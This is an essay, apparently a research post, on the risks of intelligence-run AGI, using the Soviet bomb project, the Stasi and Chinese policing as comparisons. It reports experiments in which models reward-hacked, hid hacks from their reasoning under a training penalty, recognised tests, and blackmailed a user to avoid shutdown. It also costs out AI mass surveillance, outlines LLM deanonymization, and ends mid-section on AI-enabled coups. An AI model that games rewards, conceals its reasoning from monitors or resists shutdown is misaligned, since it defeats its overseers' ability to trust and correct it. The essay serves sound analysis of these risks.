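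It is hard to tell what an AI model will do when nobody is checking. Developers train models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a shortcut also earns a high score, training strengthens the shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model whose task is to make a program pass its tests may write code that recognises those tests and returns the expected answers. It gets the same score as a model that wrote a working program, so the fault goes unnoticed until someone needs the program for real work.

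High scores don't rule out worse behaviour either. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. A year earlier, the same researchers had reported that models in an experimental scenario blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. This shows that a capable model can act against the people it is working for, but because the scenario was experimental, it is a poor guide to how often models do such things in ordinary use.

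Whether it is a fault for a model to coach a whistleblower depends on whose interests the model should serve. A spy agency would want to train the habit out, while a parliament that oversees the agency might want to keep it. Nobody had to settle such a question to decide whether the Soviet bomb had worked.

Models also reason more than they used to about how people are testing or grading them. OpenAI found this increase in alignment tests, capability tests and games, and calls the behaviour "metagaming". It does not regard metagaming as harmful in itself, but thinks a model would need it to get round monitoring or safety training. A model that recognises a test might behave well only until the test ends. The bomb projects did not have this problem, because plutonium behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers both awareness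 of being tested and deliberate underperformance.

Testers are also limited to finding what they think to look for. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for it did not exist yet.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

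Many models work through a problem in text before they answer. Overseers can read this text, or have another model read it, and it is useful evidence about what the model is trying to do. When a model is about to take a shortcut, signs of it often appear in the text.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reported on 13 October that Google had accidentally made a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence in one of its training runs. A penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning, so the model could avoid some of the penalty by taking a shortcut without mentioning it.

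Cheng quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. But signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the number then grew in line with the signs of shortcuts in its solutions. The shortcuts it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the ones it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46.

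In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the grader, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. It is therefore fairly safe to attribute the effect to the penalty rather than to training in general. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect in a frontier model could be larger or smaller. Google cites the result as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

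### Frightened staff

An agency that punishes its engineers for reporting faults may well get fewer reports and more hidden faults, but inferring this from models is reasoning by analogy. Training made some kinds of text less likely without making the model afraid, and Google did not measure how people behave. People can also fear a punishment they have never received, which could make the effect stronger, but some report faults anyway out of conscience or professional pride.

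During China's Great Leap Forward in 1958, local officials were under pressure to show that the campaign was working, so they reported larger and larger harvests. The government announced a harvest of 375 million tonnes of grain, but later lowered the official figure to about 200 million. The state calculated its share of the grain from the inflated reports, which made the famine worse. In principle anyone could have weighed the grain, but the people who did the weighing had good reasons to lie. Officials could not inflate the result when the same party tested a working atomic bomb six years later.

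The 1949 test also gave the frightened Soviet bomb designers a reason to find faults early, because they knew that any fault they hid would probably come out during the test, with Beria watching. An engineer on an intelligence-run AGI project would be in a position more like that of the grain officials. If she noticed that the model behaved differently when it seemed to recognise a test, reporting this would delay the project, and her superiors might look for someone to blame. If she kept quiet, the scores would stay excellent. The fault might not show for years, and even then people might not connect it with her.

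Staff at private companies also have reasons to keep quiet about bad results, which can delay a launch or upset investors. But they can resign, and in the United States they don't risk being sent to a labour camp for reporting bad news.

### Radioactive waste in the Techa River

The Soviet bomb project also had problems that a test explosion could not reveal. In 1949, the year of the first test, the plutonium plant at Chelyabinsk-40 began releasing radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river in the Urals. About 28,000 people lived in villages along the river, where they drank the water, fished and grazed their cattle on the banks. Most of the radioactivity entered the river between early 1950 and late 1951.

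The project's own specialists surveyed the river in the summer of 1951 and found heavy contamination. The plant then diverted most of the waste into Lake Karachay, which has no outlet. Officials could not explain the danger to the villagers without revealing what the plant made, so they restricted use of the river without giving the real reason, and many people kept using it. The authorities eventually moved about 7,500 people away, but most of the moves came in 1953 or later and they continued for years. Researchers who later followed about 30,000 people from the villages found that leukaemia and other cancers increased with radiation dose.

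Besides secrecy, the causes included haste and a shortage of waste storage at the plant. The Americans also released radioactivity from their plutonium plant at Hanford without telling people nearby, who did not learn the details until 1986, so this can happen without someone like Beria in charge. But secrecy excluded the people most likely to raise the alarm early. A village doctor who saw strange blood counts would not have known what to suspect, and one who guessed the cause would have had nobody safe to tell.

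Secrecy also hid a later accident from other countries. In September 1957 a waste tank at the same site exploded after its cooling system failed, and the Soviet government did not admit it until 1989. Zhores Medvedev mentioned the disaster in *New Scientist* in 1976, while in exile in London, and the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called the idea rubbish. Medvedev then built much of his case from Soviet scientific papers that described radioactive lakes and animals without explaining where so much radioactivity had come from. He was right, but by the time his article appeared, engineers elsewhere who handled similar waste had gone nearly twenty years without a public account of what could go wrong.

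### The halt to published US evaluations

The Trump administration reportedly made AI models harder for outsiders to check by telling the US Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. This account, in Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026), dates from 10 June and relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The centre did stop publishing and had not resumed by early November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

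Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June. His main argument was about competition with China. The centre had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and found security flaws in DeepSeek's, so that businesses could avoid them. He also argued that open findings help later researchers, and that outside groups and companies need them to understand frontier AI. He wanted the centre to publish its research "to the extent possible" and to work alongside the NSA, which was to help develop classified benchmarks.

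That qualification allows the objection that some findings would help attackers. A report that explains which model can break into which kind of system, and how the testers got past its safeguards, is partly a set of instructions for doing so. Budd himself accepts that foreign states might steal American technology or corrupt the data that models learn from. Keeping test questions secret also makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models on the answers.

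The reply is a strong argument for withholding methods and unfixed flaws, but a much weaker one for withholding overall results. The centre could publish its conclusions, hold back the details until the developer had fixed the problem, and show the full report to outside experts with security clearances. Stopping publication completely also hides findings that would embarrass a company or an official without helping any attacker, and outsiders cannot tell how many of those there are.

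Outsiders can't examine the government's testing rules either. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September the administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The administration then declined to hand over key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

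The centre is in a weak position to resist political pressure. Recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it has no permanent leader, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. ABC News reports that critics worry officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but extra money would not help outsiders much if the results stayed secret.

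American AI companies are still far less secretive than Chelyabinsk-40 was, because they publish some of their own bad results. Google disclosed its mistake with the reasoning penalty, and people outside the company were discussing the figures within days. Other developers can now avoid the same mistake. A spy agency that made it would probably have classified it.

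## Using AGI to watch a population

Beria's police did a great deal to help build the Soviet bomb, but having it didn't help them with daily work such as finding out who had written a leaflet or whether a factory was about to strike. AGI could help with both, because working such things out from what people say, write and do is intellectual work.

To watch a population, a state has to collect what people say and do, read it, link it to named people, judge whether it matters and choose whom to act against. All of these steps used to need people, so a state could watch only as much as its staff could handle.

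### The Stasi's staff and informers

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, probably came closer than any other secret police of its time to watching everyone. On 31 October 1989, days before the Berlin Wall opened, it had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 inhabitants, according to the German Federal Archives' reader *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*. The Soviet KGB had one for nearly 600 inhabitants.

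The Stasi also had about twice as many informers as staff. BStU, the archive of the Stasi's records, puts the number of informers at 189,000. According to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008), the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs arrived at that figure, which replaced an earlier estimate of 174,000. Staff and informers together made up roughly one East German in 60. At the same ratios, a country of 300 million would need about 1.7 million secret police and 3.5 million informers.

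The 91,000 included many people who did not spy on anyone, such as passport officers at the border and the saleswomen who served the party leaders' housing estate. From the 1960s, only a fairly small part of the staff dealt with dissidents, critical writers and the churches, while mass surveillance and its paperwork took up more and more people. The ministry had about 16,000 staff in 1956 and grew fastest between 1968 and 1982. From 1983 it could hardly grow because the state was running out of money.

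The Stasi needed informers at pub tables and family parties because people who risk punishment for disagreeing hide what they think. The workers' uprising of 17 June 1953 had taken the ministry completely by surprise. Machine surveillance has the same problem, because a model that reads every message in the country picks up only what people are willing to put in a message, and they will put in less once they know about the model.

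### Letters, telephone calls and the card index

The Stasi came much closer to collecting everything than to reading it. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi files, all post went through hidden checkpoints in East Germany's 15 letter-sorting offices, where Stasi officers in postal uniforms picked out envelopes by address or appearance. Couriers took the envelopes to Stasi buildings, where staff steamed them open, copied the letters and resealed them, usually within 12 hours. This work occupied 2,192 officers in October 1989.

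According to a Stasi officer's internal thesis, one evaluator read about 800 items of mail a day in the 1970s. In an eight-hour day, that left 36 seconds to read each item, whatever the handwriting, and check it against a growing list of suspicious signs. Arno Polzin, who wrote the Bundesarchiv reader's chapter on the subject, doubts that anyone could keep this up. By the 1980s the Leipzig office had machines that could open and reseal up to 1,000 letters a shift, but the Stasi did not have the staff to read that many in every district. The Stasi could have listened to at most 4,000 telephone calls at once, and it had far too few people to analyse them.

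Linking people to one another was clerical work. Officers noted who wrote to whom, filed the connections alphabetically by name, and added details from the police register of residents. Over the years this became an extremely dense collection of data about people's friends and relatives, kept on cards that staff had to write and look up by hand.

By its last decade, the Stasi had machines for opening letters and tapping lines, but it mainly lacked people to read and think about the results. Today's intelligence services have a similar shortage. "Volume has always been a problem," David Imbordino, the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, told a conference in September 2026, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. He expected AI to let analysts sort through far more material and to greatly speed up work that now takes days or weeks.

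### What it costs a machine to read everything

Suppose a country's 300 million people each send 50 short messages a day, and a human reader needs five seconds for each. Reading all 15 billion messages would take about 21 million hours a day. With eight-hour shifts, the state would need 2.6 million readers on duty for these messages alone, and more to cover weekends. That is one reader for every 115 inhabitants, a larger share of the population than the Stasi's entire full-time staff made up in East Germany.

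A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and AI companies charge by the token. If a message averages 40 tokens, the country produces 600 billion tokens a day. At $0.10 per million tokens, a model could read them all for $60,000 a day, or about $22 million a year.

That price is realistic for a small model. Google charged exactly $0.10 per million tokens of input for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which it released in 2025. Since the cost of a given level of performance has kept falling, a model of the same quality should cost less now. But a small model that reads each message separately would miss a lot. "Same place as last time" means nothing without the earlier conversation, and a larger model would be better at spotting a hint or a joke. Both improvements cost money:

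| What the model reads | Price per million tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message alone | $0.10 | $60,000 | $22 million |
| Each message with the 49 before it | $0.10 | $3 million | $1.1 billion |
| Each message alone, with a larger model | $5 | $3 million | $1.1 billion |
| Each message with the 49 before it, with a larger model | $5 | $150 million | $55 billion |

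The cost in the last row is about half of what the United States spends on all its intelligence agencies. A sensible service would avoid that cost by having the small model read everything and pass the most suspicious 1% to the larger one, which would then read those messages in context. This would cost about $1.6 million a day, or roughly $570 million a year.

These figures leave out several expenses. The model has to output its verdicts, and companies charge more for output than for input. Phone calls, photographs and video take much more computing than text. The state also has to obtain and store the messages. Many apps encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, so an intelligence service would have to break into the phones, force the app's owner to help or ban the app. All this could easily cost more than having the model read the messages. Even so, human readers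 would cost $260 million a day at a daily wage of only $100, so AI removes the expense that would have made the scheme unworkable.

### Putting names to anonymous writing

A phone company can usually tell the police which subscriber sent a message. An anonymous account on a foreign website is harder to trace, because the website may ignore the police. A good investigator can sometimes identify the writer from small details such as a home town, a former job or an unusual hobby, but this can take hours, so the police reserve it for people who matter to them.

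In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can identify the people behind anonymous online accounts. One experiment used 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers already knew who they were. A model summarised each member's posts, leaving out names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web for the person described. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and declined to guess for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

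In a larger experiment, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A model condensed each account's posts into a short biography. Software turned the biographies into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar people, and picked the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile. A cheap model chose the likeliest of these, and a stronger model checked the choice and gave it a confidence score. The researchers could then discard low-scoring matches. With the cutoff set so that 99% of the remaining matches were correct, they still found 45.1% of the people. An older technique, based on an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

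Opening a new account doesn't give much protection either. The researchers split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later set, at least a year apart, and treated the two sets as if they came from different people. At the same 99% accuracy, the method matched about a third of the users. People who write a lot are the easiest to find. In a test that used only opinions about films, the method found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, with 90% of its matches correct.

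Lermen and colleagues warn that their targets were probably easier to find than most, since someone who links to a LinkedIn page is not trying very hard to hide. The right person was also always in the pool in these tests. A police force may be looking for someone who is not in its records, in which case every match it gets is wrong. A bigger pool also makes the search harder. The researchers estimate that with 100 million candidates they would find about 27% of the targets, with 90% of matches correct, but this is a long extrapolation from a pool of 89,000.

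The models used the same clues a skilled investigator would have noticed, but they cost less. At $4 per person, a police force could try to identify 10,000 anonymous critics for $40,000. Even if it failed with two-thirds of them, it would have more than 3,000 names.

### Three million suspects

Once a service has read the messages and named the writers, it has to judge who is dangerous. Here even a very good model makes a huge number of mistakes, because so few people are real targets. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 is someone the service really wants to find, such as the organiser of a banned movement. Suppose also that the model flags 99% of these people and correctly clears 99% of everyone else. In a country of 300 million, the result looks like this:

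| | Total | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 30,000 | 29,700 | 300 |
| Everyone else | 299,970,000 | 2,999,700 | 296,970,300 |

The model flags just over 3 million people, and about 99% of them are innocent.

A second test that was just as accurate but made unrelated mistakes would narrow the flagged group to about 29,400 targets and 30,000 innocent people, so about half of the people flagged would be targets. But two models that read the same messages will tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both would flag someone who jokes about blowing up the tax office. To do much better, the service would need new evidence about each person, which used to mean sending out an officer. AGI could do much of that investigation too, by going through a suspect's bank records, travel and contacts.

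For police who have to prove their cases in court, false alarms on this scale are a strong argument against screening everybody. They may matter much less to a coercive apparatus, because most of the harm falls on the innocent people. Rather than arrest 3 million people, it can refuse them passports or send someone to warn them. A person who gets such a visit, guilty or not, will probably be more careful afterwards, and so will the neighbours. If nobody knows what caused the visit, the neighbours will avoid anything that might have.

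*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes how Chinese police responded to the "White Paper" protests against strict Covid lockdowns in 2022. Police tracked down even protesters who had covered their faces and had no contact with officers, visited them at home and warned them never to protest again. In Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, early versions of a police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform wrongly classed some people as high-risk, and police had orders to follow the system without question.

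In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) used public documents, audits and press investigations to compare six AI systems for surveillance, policing and war, including the one in Xinjiang. They found that human oversight can be ineffective, and not only in autocracies, when users comply poorly with safeguards such as rules that require a person to check the machine's answer.

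False alarms waste officers' time on harmless people while the 300 targets that the model missed carry on, and they turn loyal citizens against the apparatus. A service that badly needs to find a few real plotters therefore has much more reason to want accuracy than one that mainly wants a quiet population.

### AI in Chinese censorship, policing and courts

China is the best place to look for evidence of a one-party state using language models in this work, and Ryan and colleagues have compiled the most detailed account. The Human Rights Foundation funded their study. For policing and the courts, they relied mostly on Chinese procurement notices, state media and official announcements. They warn that officials and vendors both have a motive to exaggerate what their systems can do, and they did not try to check each claim.

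The researchers tested censorship themselves by showing four Chinese models and two American ones 160 images on 12 sensitive topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, along with harmless images for comparison. They asked each model to describe the picture and explain its meaning in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran every test three times. On Alibaba's own international service, its Qwen model answered fewer than 30% of the prompts with sensitive images. On an American company's servers, the same model answered 98% of them in English, 80% in simplified Chinese and 65% in traditional Chinese. Because the model still refused some prompts there, part of the censorship is probably in its weights rather than in a filter that Alibaba adds.

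Alibaba's service also refused some pictures of protests that had nothing to do with China, such as Black Lives Matter marches. It answered only 85% of the prompts in that group, while Qwen on the American servers answered them all. A filter that flags any protest makes many mistakes, but a censor would rather block a harmless picture than miss a forbidden one.

Censorship companies still needed human reviewers in 2025. Ryan and colleagues reviewed about 100 job advertisements for content reviewers and found that employers wanted "political acumen" and a feel for the news, because software missed satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the party would tolerate. Most of the jobs paid between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month ($420 to $840). The reviewers also had to report the software's mistakes so that engineers could improve it, which helped to automate their own jobs. AGI would, by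 definition, be able to do the work of a graduate reviewer.

The state is also trying to improve how AI handles minority languages. Commercial Chinese models are poor at Uyghur and Tibetan because too few people speak them to make a good market. In 2023, the Education Ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that builds models for Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. Its stated aims include a platform to monitor public opinion in these languages and give early warning of trouble.

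Police have mainly used AI to connect data that the state already had. Shanghai's Pudong district has a "City Brain" that combines feeds from cameras, sensors and emergency calls. A 2023 procurement document for one town in the district specifies software that can spot illegally parked cars and raise an alarm when crowds gather. In 2020 a police newspaper reported that Hangzhou's equivalent system had recognised a fugitive in the street and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. Hangzhou added a DeepSeek language model to its system in February 2025, and many local police forces announced similar plans that year. Ryan and colleagues thought these uses were still at a fairly early stage.

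The courts have gone further in using software to judge people. Since 2019 Shanghai has had a case-handling platform, the 206 System, that combines data from police, prosecutors and judges. It estimates how dangerous a suspect is, to help officials decide whether to make an arrest or suspend a sentence. Two academics with inside access found that such decisions drew on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation but not how the system had reached it.

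Shanghai's prosecutors have also trained language models on more than 200,000 legal documents. If the model recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and fill in an approval form for a superior. This may be the most worrying detail in the study, because although a human still officially decides, prosecutors can avoid paperwork and a superior's attention by agreeing with the model. The courts are unlikely to correct the result, since they acquitted only 418 people in all of China in 2024.

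### Facial recognition and protest

None of this shows that AI reduces opposition. The best evidence on whether it does concerns an older technology, facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of more than 9,000 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts. It found that local police bought more facial-recognition AI in the months after unrest in their area.

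It is harder to establish whether the purchases worked, because police buy cameras where they expect trouble. To deal with this, the economists used the weather, which affects how much people protest but is outside police control. When the weather favoured protest, places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition had less unrest than other places did on similar days.

This is decent evidence, though not proof, that the technology suppresses protest. The records of unrest come from news reports, and places with more cameras may also have become better at keeping protests out of the news. The cameras didn't prevent the White Paper protests of 2022, although they helped police find the protesters afterwards.

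The economists also found that in the two years after winning one of these contracts, a firm produced about 50% more software than before, including products for commercial customers. One likely reason is that police work gave the firms access to huge collections of faces they could not have got elsewhere. Unlike Anthropic in jhallard's imagined takeover, the Chinese firms had the state as a paying customer, and they got better at AI by helping it watch people.

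### Personal records that the US government can buy

In a democracy, courts limit some of this surveillance. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. But many phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers sell that data. US agencies have taken the view that they don't need a warrant for data that anyone can buy.

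The records on sale cover Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, as Amodei pointed out in his February statement. The intelligence agencies have acknowledged that buying these records raises privacy concerns, and members of Congress from both parties oppose the practice.

Most of these records are harmless separately. One might show that a phone spent Tuesday evening at a church hall, and another that its owner had been reading about rent strikes. Given enough time, an analyst could always combine such records for one suspect. Amodei claims that AI can do it for everybody, automatically. He had an interest in making the danger sound serious, since he was defending his company's refusal to sign a contract, but the evidence supports him. Brokers may leave out people's names, but this does little to hide them. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which four points of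 place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. Their own experiments suggest that models can now identify people from ordinary prose in a similar way.

Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* quotes two people who have some sympathy with the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use". Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS calls it completely reasonable for the Pentagon to want full control of its capabilities within the law, but thinks the lack of clear rules breeds distrust. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, thinks the department already has sufficient policies on AI and autonomous weapons, and attributes the dispute mostly to "personalities and politics".

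Horowitz may well be right about the quarrel, but that doesn't resolve the concern about purchased data. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policies, and the law that limits those policies allows it to buy the data. Trump's June memorandum has the same gap because it bans only unlawful surveillance, and surveillance using purchased data is mostly lawful. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that neither the Pentagon nor a company, however well-meaning, should make these decisions, and that the rules need updating.

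In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required agencies to get a court order before buying many of these records, but the Senate never voted on it.

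## Using AGI in place of people who could refuse orders

Even a state that has identified its opponents needs people to act against them. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi had expected the march, and the authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen. But some militiamen refused to turn up, no clear order to attack came from Berlin, and local officials let the march go past, a month before the Berlin Wall opened.

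Human enforcers can refuse a ruler's orders, carry them out too slowly to matter, warn the victims, leak the plan, or turn their weapons on the ruler. David Hume wrote in 1741 that a Roman emperor could drive his subjects "like brute beasts" but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". A ruler whose guards were machines might not have to persuade anyone.

### Guards strong enough to overthrow the ruler

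Rulers face a problem that political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. A force strong enough to protect a ruler from his enemies is also strong enough to overthrow him, but weakening it may leave him unprotected. According to a count cited in Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke the official rules or conventions, and almost half involved the military.

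Most dictators leave everyday repression to the police and security agencies. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (Svolik 2012) points out that these agencies cannot stop an uprising of tens of thousands of people. The army is therefore the last resort, but a ruler who relies on it for repression has to give it weapons, money and privileges, which it can then use against him.

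Tunisia's presidents dealt with this by keeping the army small, poorly equipped and out of politics. They accepted more risk from the public to reduce the risk from their soldiers. When protests overwhelmed the police in the winter of 2010–11, President Ben Ali ordered the army to help. According to Svolik, the army's chief of staff, General Rachid Ammar, refused after seeing the size of the protests, and Ben Ali fled the country.

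Cuban governments in the 1930s had the opposite problem. They could not keep order without the army. In 1936 President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill that expanded the army's role in rural schools. The army's chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez. Congress expected a coup if it refused, so it removed the president.

An army can also end a regime by doing nothing to defend it. Paine (2022) argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little reason to save the ruler unless the rebels are radical enough to threaten the whole elite.

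Rulers face a similar choice in organising their secret police. Greitens, in *Dictators and their Secret Police*, argues that a ruler who fears a coup should divide the work among several rival agencies and recruit from a narrow, trusted group. A ruler who fears the public should have one agency that recruits widely, because it will know more about the population. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had several rival, uncoordinated agencies and guard forces, whereas East Germany had a single agency, the Stasi. Greitens finds that divided secret police tend to be more violent, because their agents have incentives to escalate and know too little to identify the real organisers of opposition.

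### When a general has reason to stay loyal

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that the usual account of the dilemma leaves out the enemies a general inherits when he overthrows the ruler. He must defeat them to keep what he has seized, so a serious threat from outside the government can make him more loyal.

In their model, a general of competence *θ* who commands forces *m* defeats an opponent with forces *x* with probability *θm* ÷ (*θm* + *x*). If he stays loyal and defeats the outside threat, he keeps his present benefits, *b*. If he stages a coup, he has to defeat the ruler's own guards and then the outside threat. Success gives him all the benefits of power, worth 1, but the attempt costs him *c* whether or not it works. Writing *G* for his chance of defeating the guards and *T* for his chance of defeating the threat, he compares:

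Loyalty: *b* × *T*

Coup: *G* × *T* − *c*

Suppose the general's competence is 1, his forces are four times as strong as the ruler's guards, his present benefits are worth 0.5, and he loses 0.1 by staging a coup. His chance of defeating the guards is then 80%.

| Strength of the outside threat | Chance of defeating it | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the ruler's guards | 80% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
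| 12 times the ruler's guards | 25% | 0.125 | 0.10 |

The general stages a coup when the threat is small and stays loyal when it is large. A ruler who knew the size of the threat could always set the general's forces and rewards so that the general preferred to stay loyal. But a ruler who wrongly believes that the threat is large will strengthen the army, and a general who knows that the threat is small can then use that army against him.

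An intelligence service's job is to know more about threats than the ruler does. If it also ran the only AGI able to analyse the evidence, the ruler would have little way to check what it told him about threats to him, including any from the service itself.

Beria controlled the police, the files and the bomb project when Stalin died in March 1953, but he fell from power less than four months later. According to *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, fear of his control over the political police was one of the main reasons his colleagues moved against him. The leaders' bodyguards obeyed Beria, as Khrushchev recalled in Time's *Khrushchev*, so the plotters turned to Marshal Georgy Zhukov and other officers. They seized Beria at a Kremlin meeting on 26 June and held him in a military bunker, where he could not reach his troops. The bomb did not help him, because he could hardly threaten to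 use it on the Kremlin. Pavel Sudoplatov, one of his senior officers, even thought the prestige Beria had gained from it was the main reason for his removal.

### Automating the security apparatus

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have served their people as well as they have largely because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Security forces connect a government to the public in two ways. A government cannot antagonise these forces too much, or badly harm the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or let someone else do so. They can also refuse particular orders, either as whole organisations or individually.

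Automation would weaken both connections. A government with mostly machine police would have fewer officers to keep content, and fewer with relatives in the crowd. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help governments predict unrest and suppress it early, which would weaken the threat of revolt, the public's last resort.

People could lose their freedom without any official intending it, because governments would have ordinary reasons to automate, such as lower costs and competition with other states. Machines under a government's control would not take bribes, build a following or object on grounds of conscience. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which need less from their taxpayers and tend to listen to them less. A state that got both its revenue and its police from AI would need its people even less than an oil state does.

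This is an argument about incentives, and no state has yet automated enough of its police to test it. It also combines two kinds of automation that may arrive at different times. AGI could read reports, choose suspects and write arrest warrants, but breaking up a crowd takes physical force, so a state would also need many capable robots or drones. In 2016, when most of the debate about autonomous weapons was about war, Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* looked at how authoritarian regimes might use them at home.

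Automating only the office work would still remove many chances to refuse. A clerk can lose a file on purpose, and an analyst can decide that a remark was only a joke and not report it. Edward Snowden was a computing contractor when he revealed to journalists in 2013 that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. An AGI could have done his job without leaking anything.

AGI might also free a ruler from the choice Greitens describes. A single agency that recruits widely knows more about the population than rival agencies staffed by the ruler's relatives. If models monitored what people say and write, the ruler could keep the rival agencies and still get the information. This is speculative, but it would remove one of the few practical reasons dictators have had to build a less violent police force.

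### A crackdown that needs ten units

Replacing only some of the enforcers could make a large difference. Suppose a crackdown needs ten units and fails if any refuses, and each unit obeys with probability 0.9. If the units decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the ruler replaces eight of them with machines that always obey, only two units can refuse, and the chance rises to 0.9², or 81%.

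The independence assumption hides a lot, because soldiers watch what other soldiers do. If the ten units always made the same decision, they would all obey 90% of the time, and replacing eight of them would gain the ruler nothing. At the other extreme, their refusals might never coincide. With ten units each refusing a tenth of the time, exactly one would then refuse on every occasion, and the crackdown would always fail. The possible results look like this:

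| Human units | If they decide independently | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 80% | 90% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Whether or not machines raise the ruler's chances by much, they make the result far more predictable. A ruler with ten human units could face anything from certain failure to probable success, while one with two can be fairly confident before giving the order.

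Dragu and Lupu (2018), in *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, explain why units tend to decide together. Once the opposition is strong enough, repression becomes a coordination game, in which each of the leader's agents decides whether to obey based on what he expects the others to do. If the agents expect one another to disobey, the leader can expect disobedience too, and is less likely to give the order.

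Machines would change those expectations, because the commander of one of the two remaining human units would know that most of the crackdown was going ahead without him and that he would be easy to single out for punishment. If this raised each commander's chance of obeying from 0.9 to 0.98, the crackdown would succeed 96% of the time.

The example also assumes that the ruler needs every unit. If any eight of the ten were enough, ten human units would succeed about 93% of the time, and eight machines could do the job. Rulers can often work around a refusal. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best armies, refused to lead it into Beijing against the protesters. His superiors replaced him and sent the troops in anyway, and a court later sentenced him to five years in prison.

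Real machines would not always carry out orders either, because they break down, and machines that run the same software can all fail together. If one fault disabled all eight machines a fifth of the time, the ruler's chance of success would fall from 81% to 65%.

Machines also obey whoever controls them, and that may not be the ruler. A plotter who wants to turn eight human units against the ruler has to win over eight commanders, any of whom might report the plot. If the units are machines that run the same software, the plotter may need only the right password or the help of the technician who installs the updates.

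### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes three ways AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. Forethought assumes AI that is better than the top human experts at things like weapons design, hacking and strategy, which is a higher bar than AGI.

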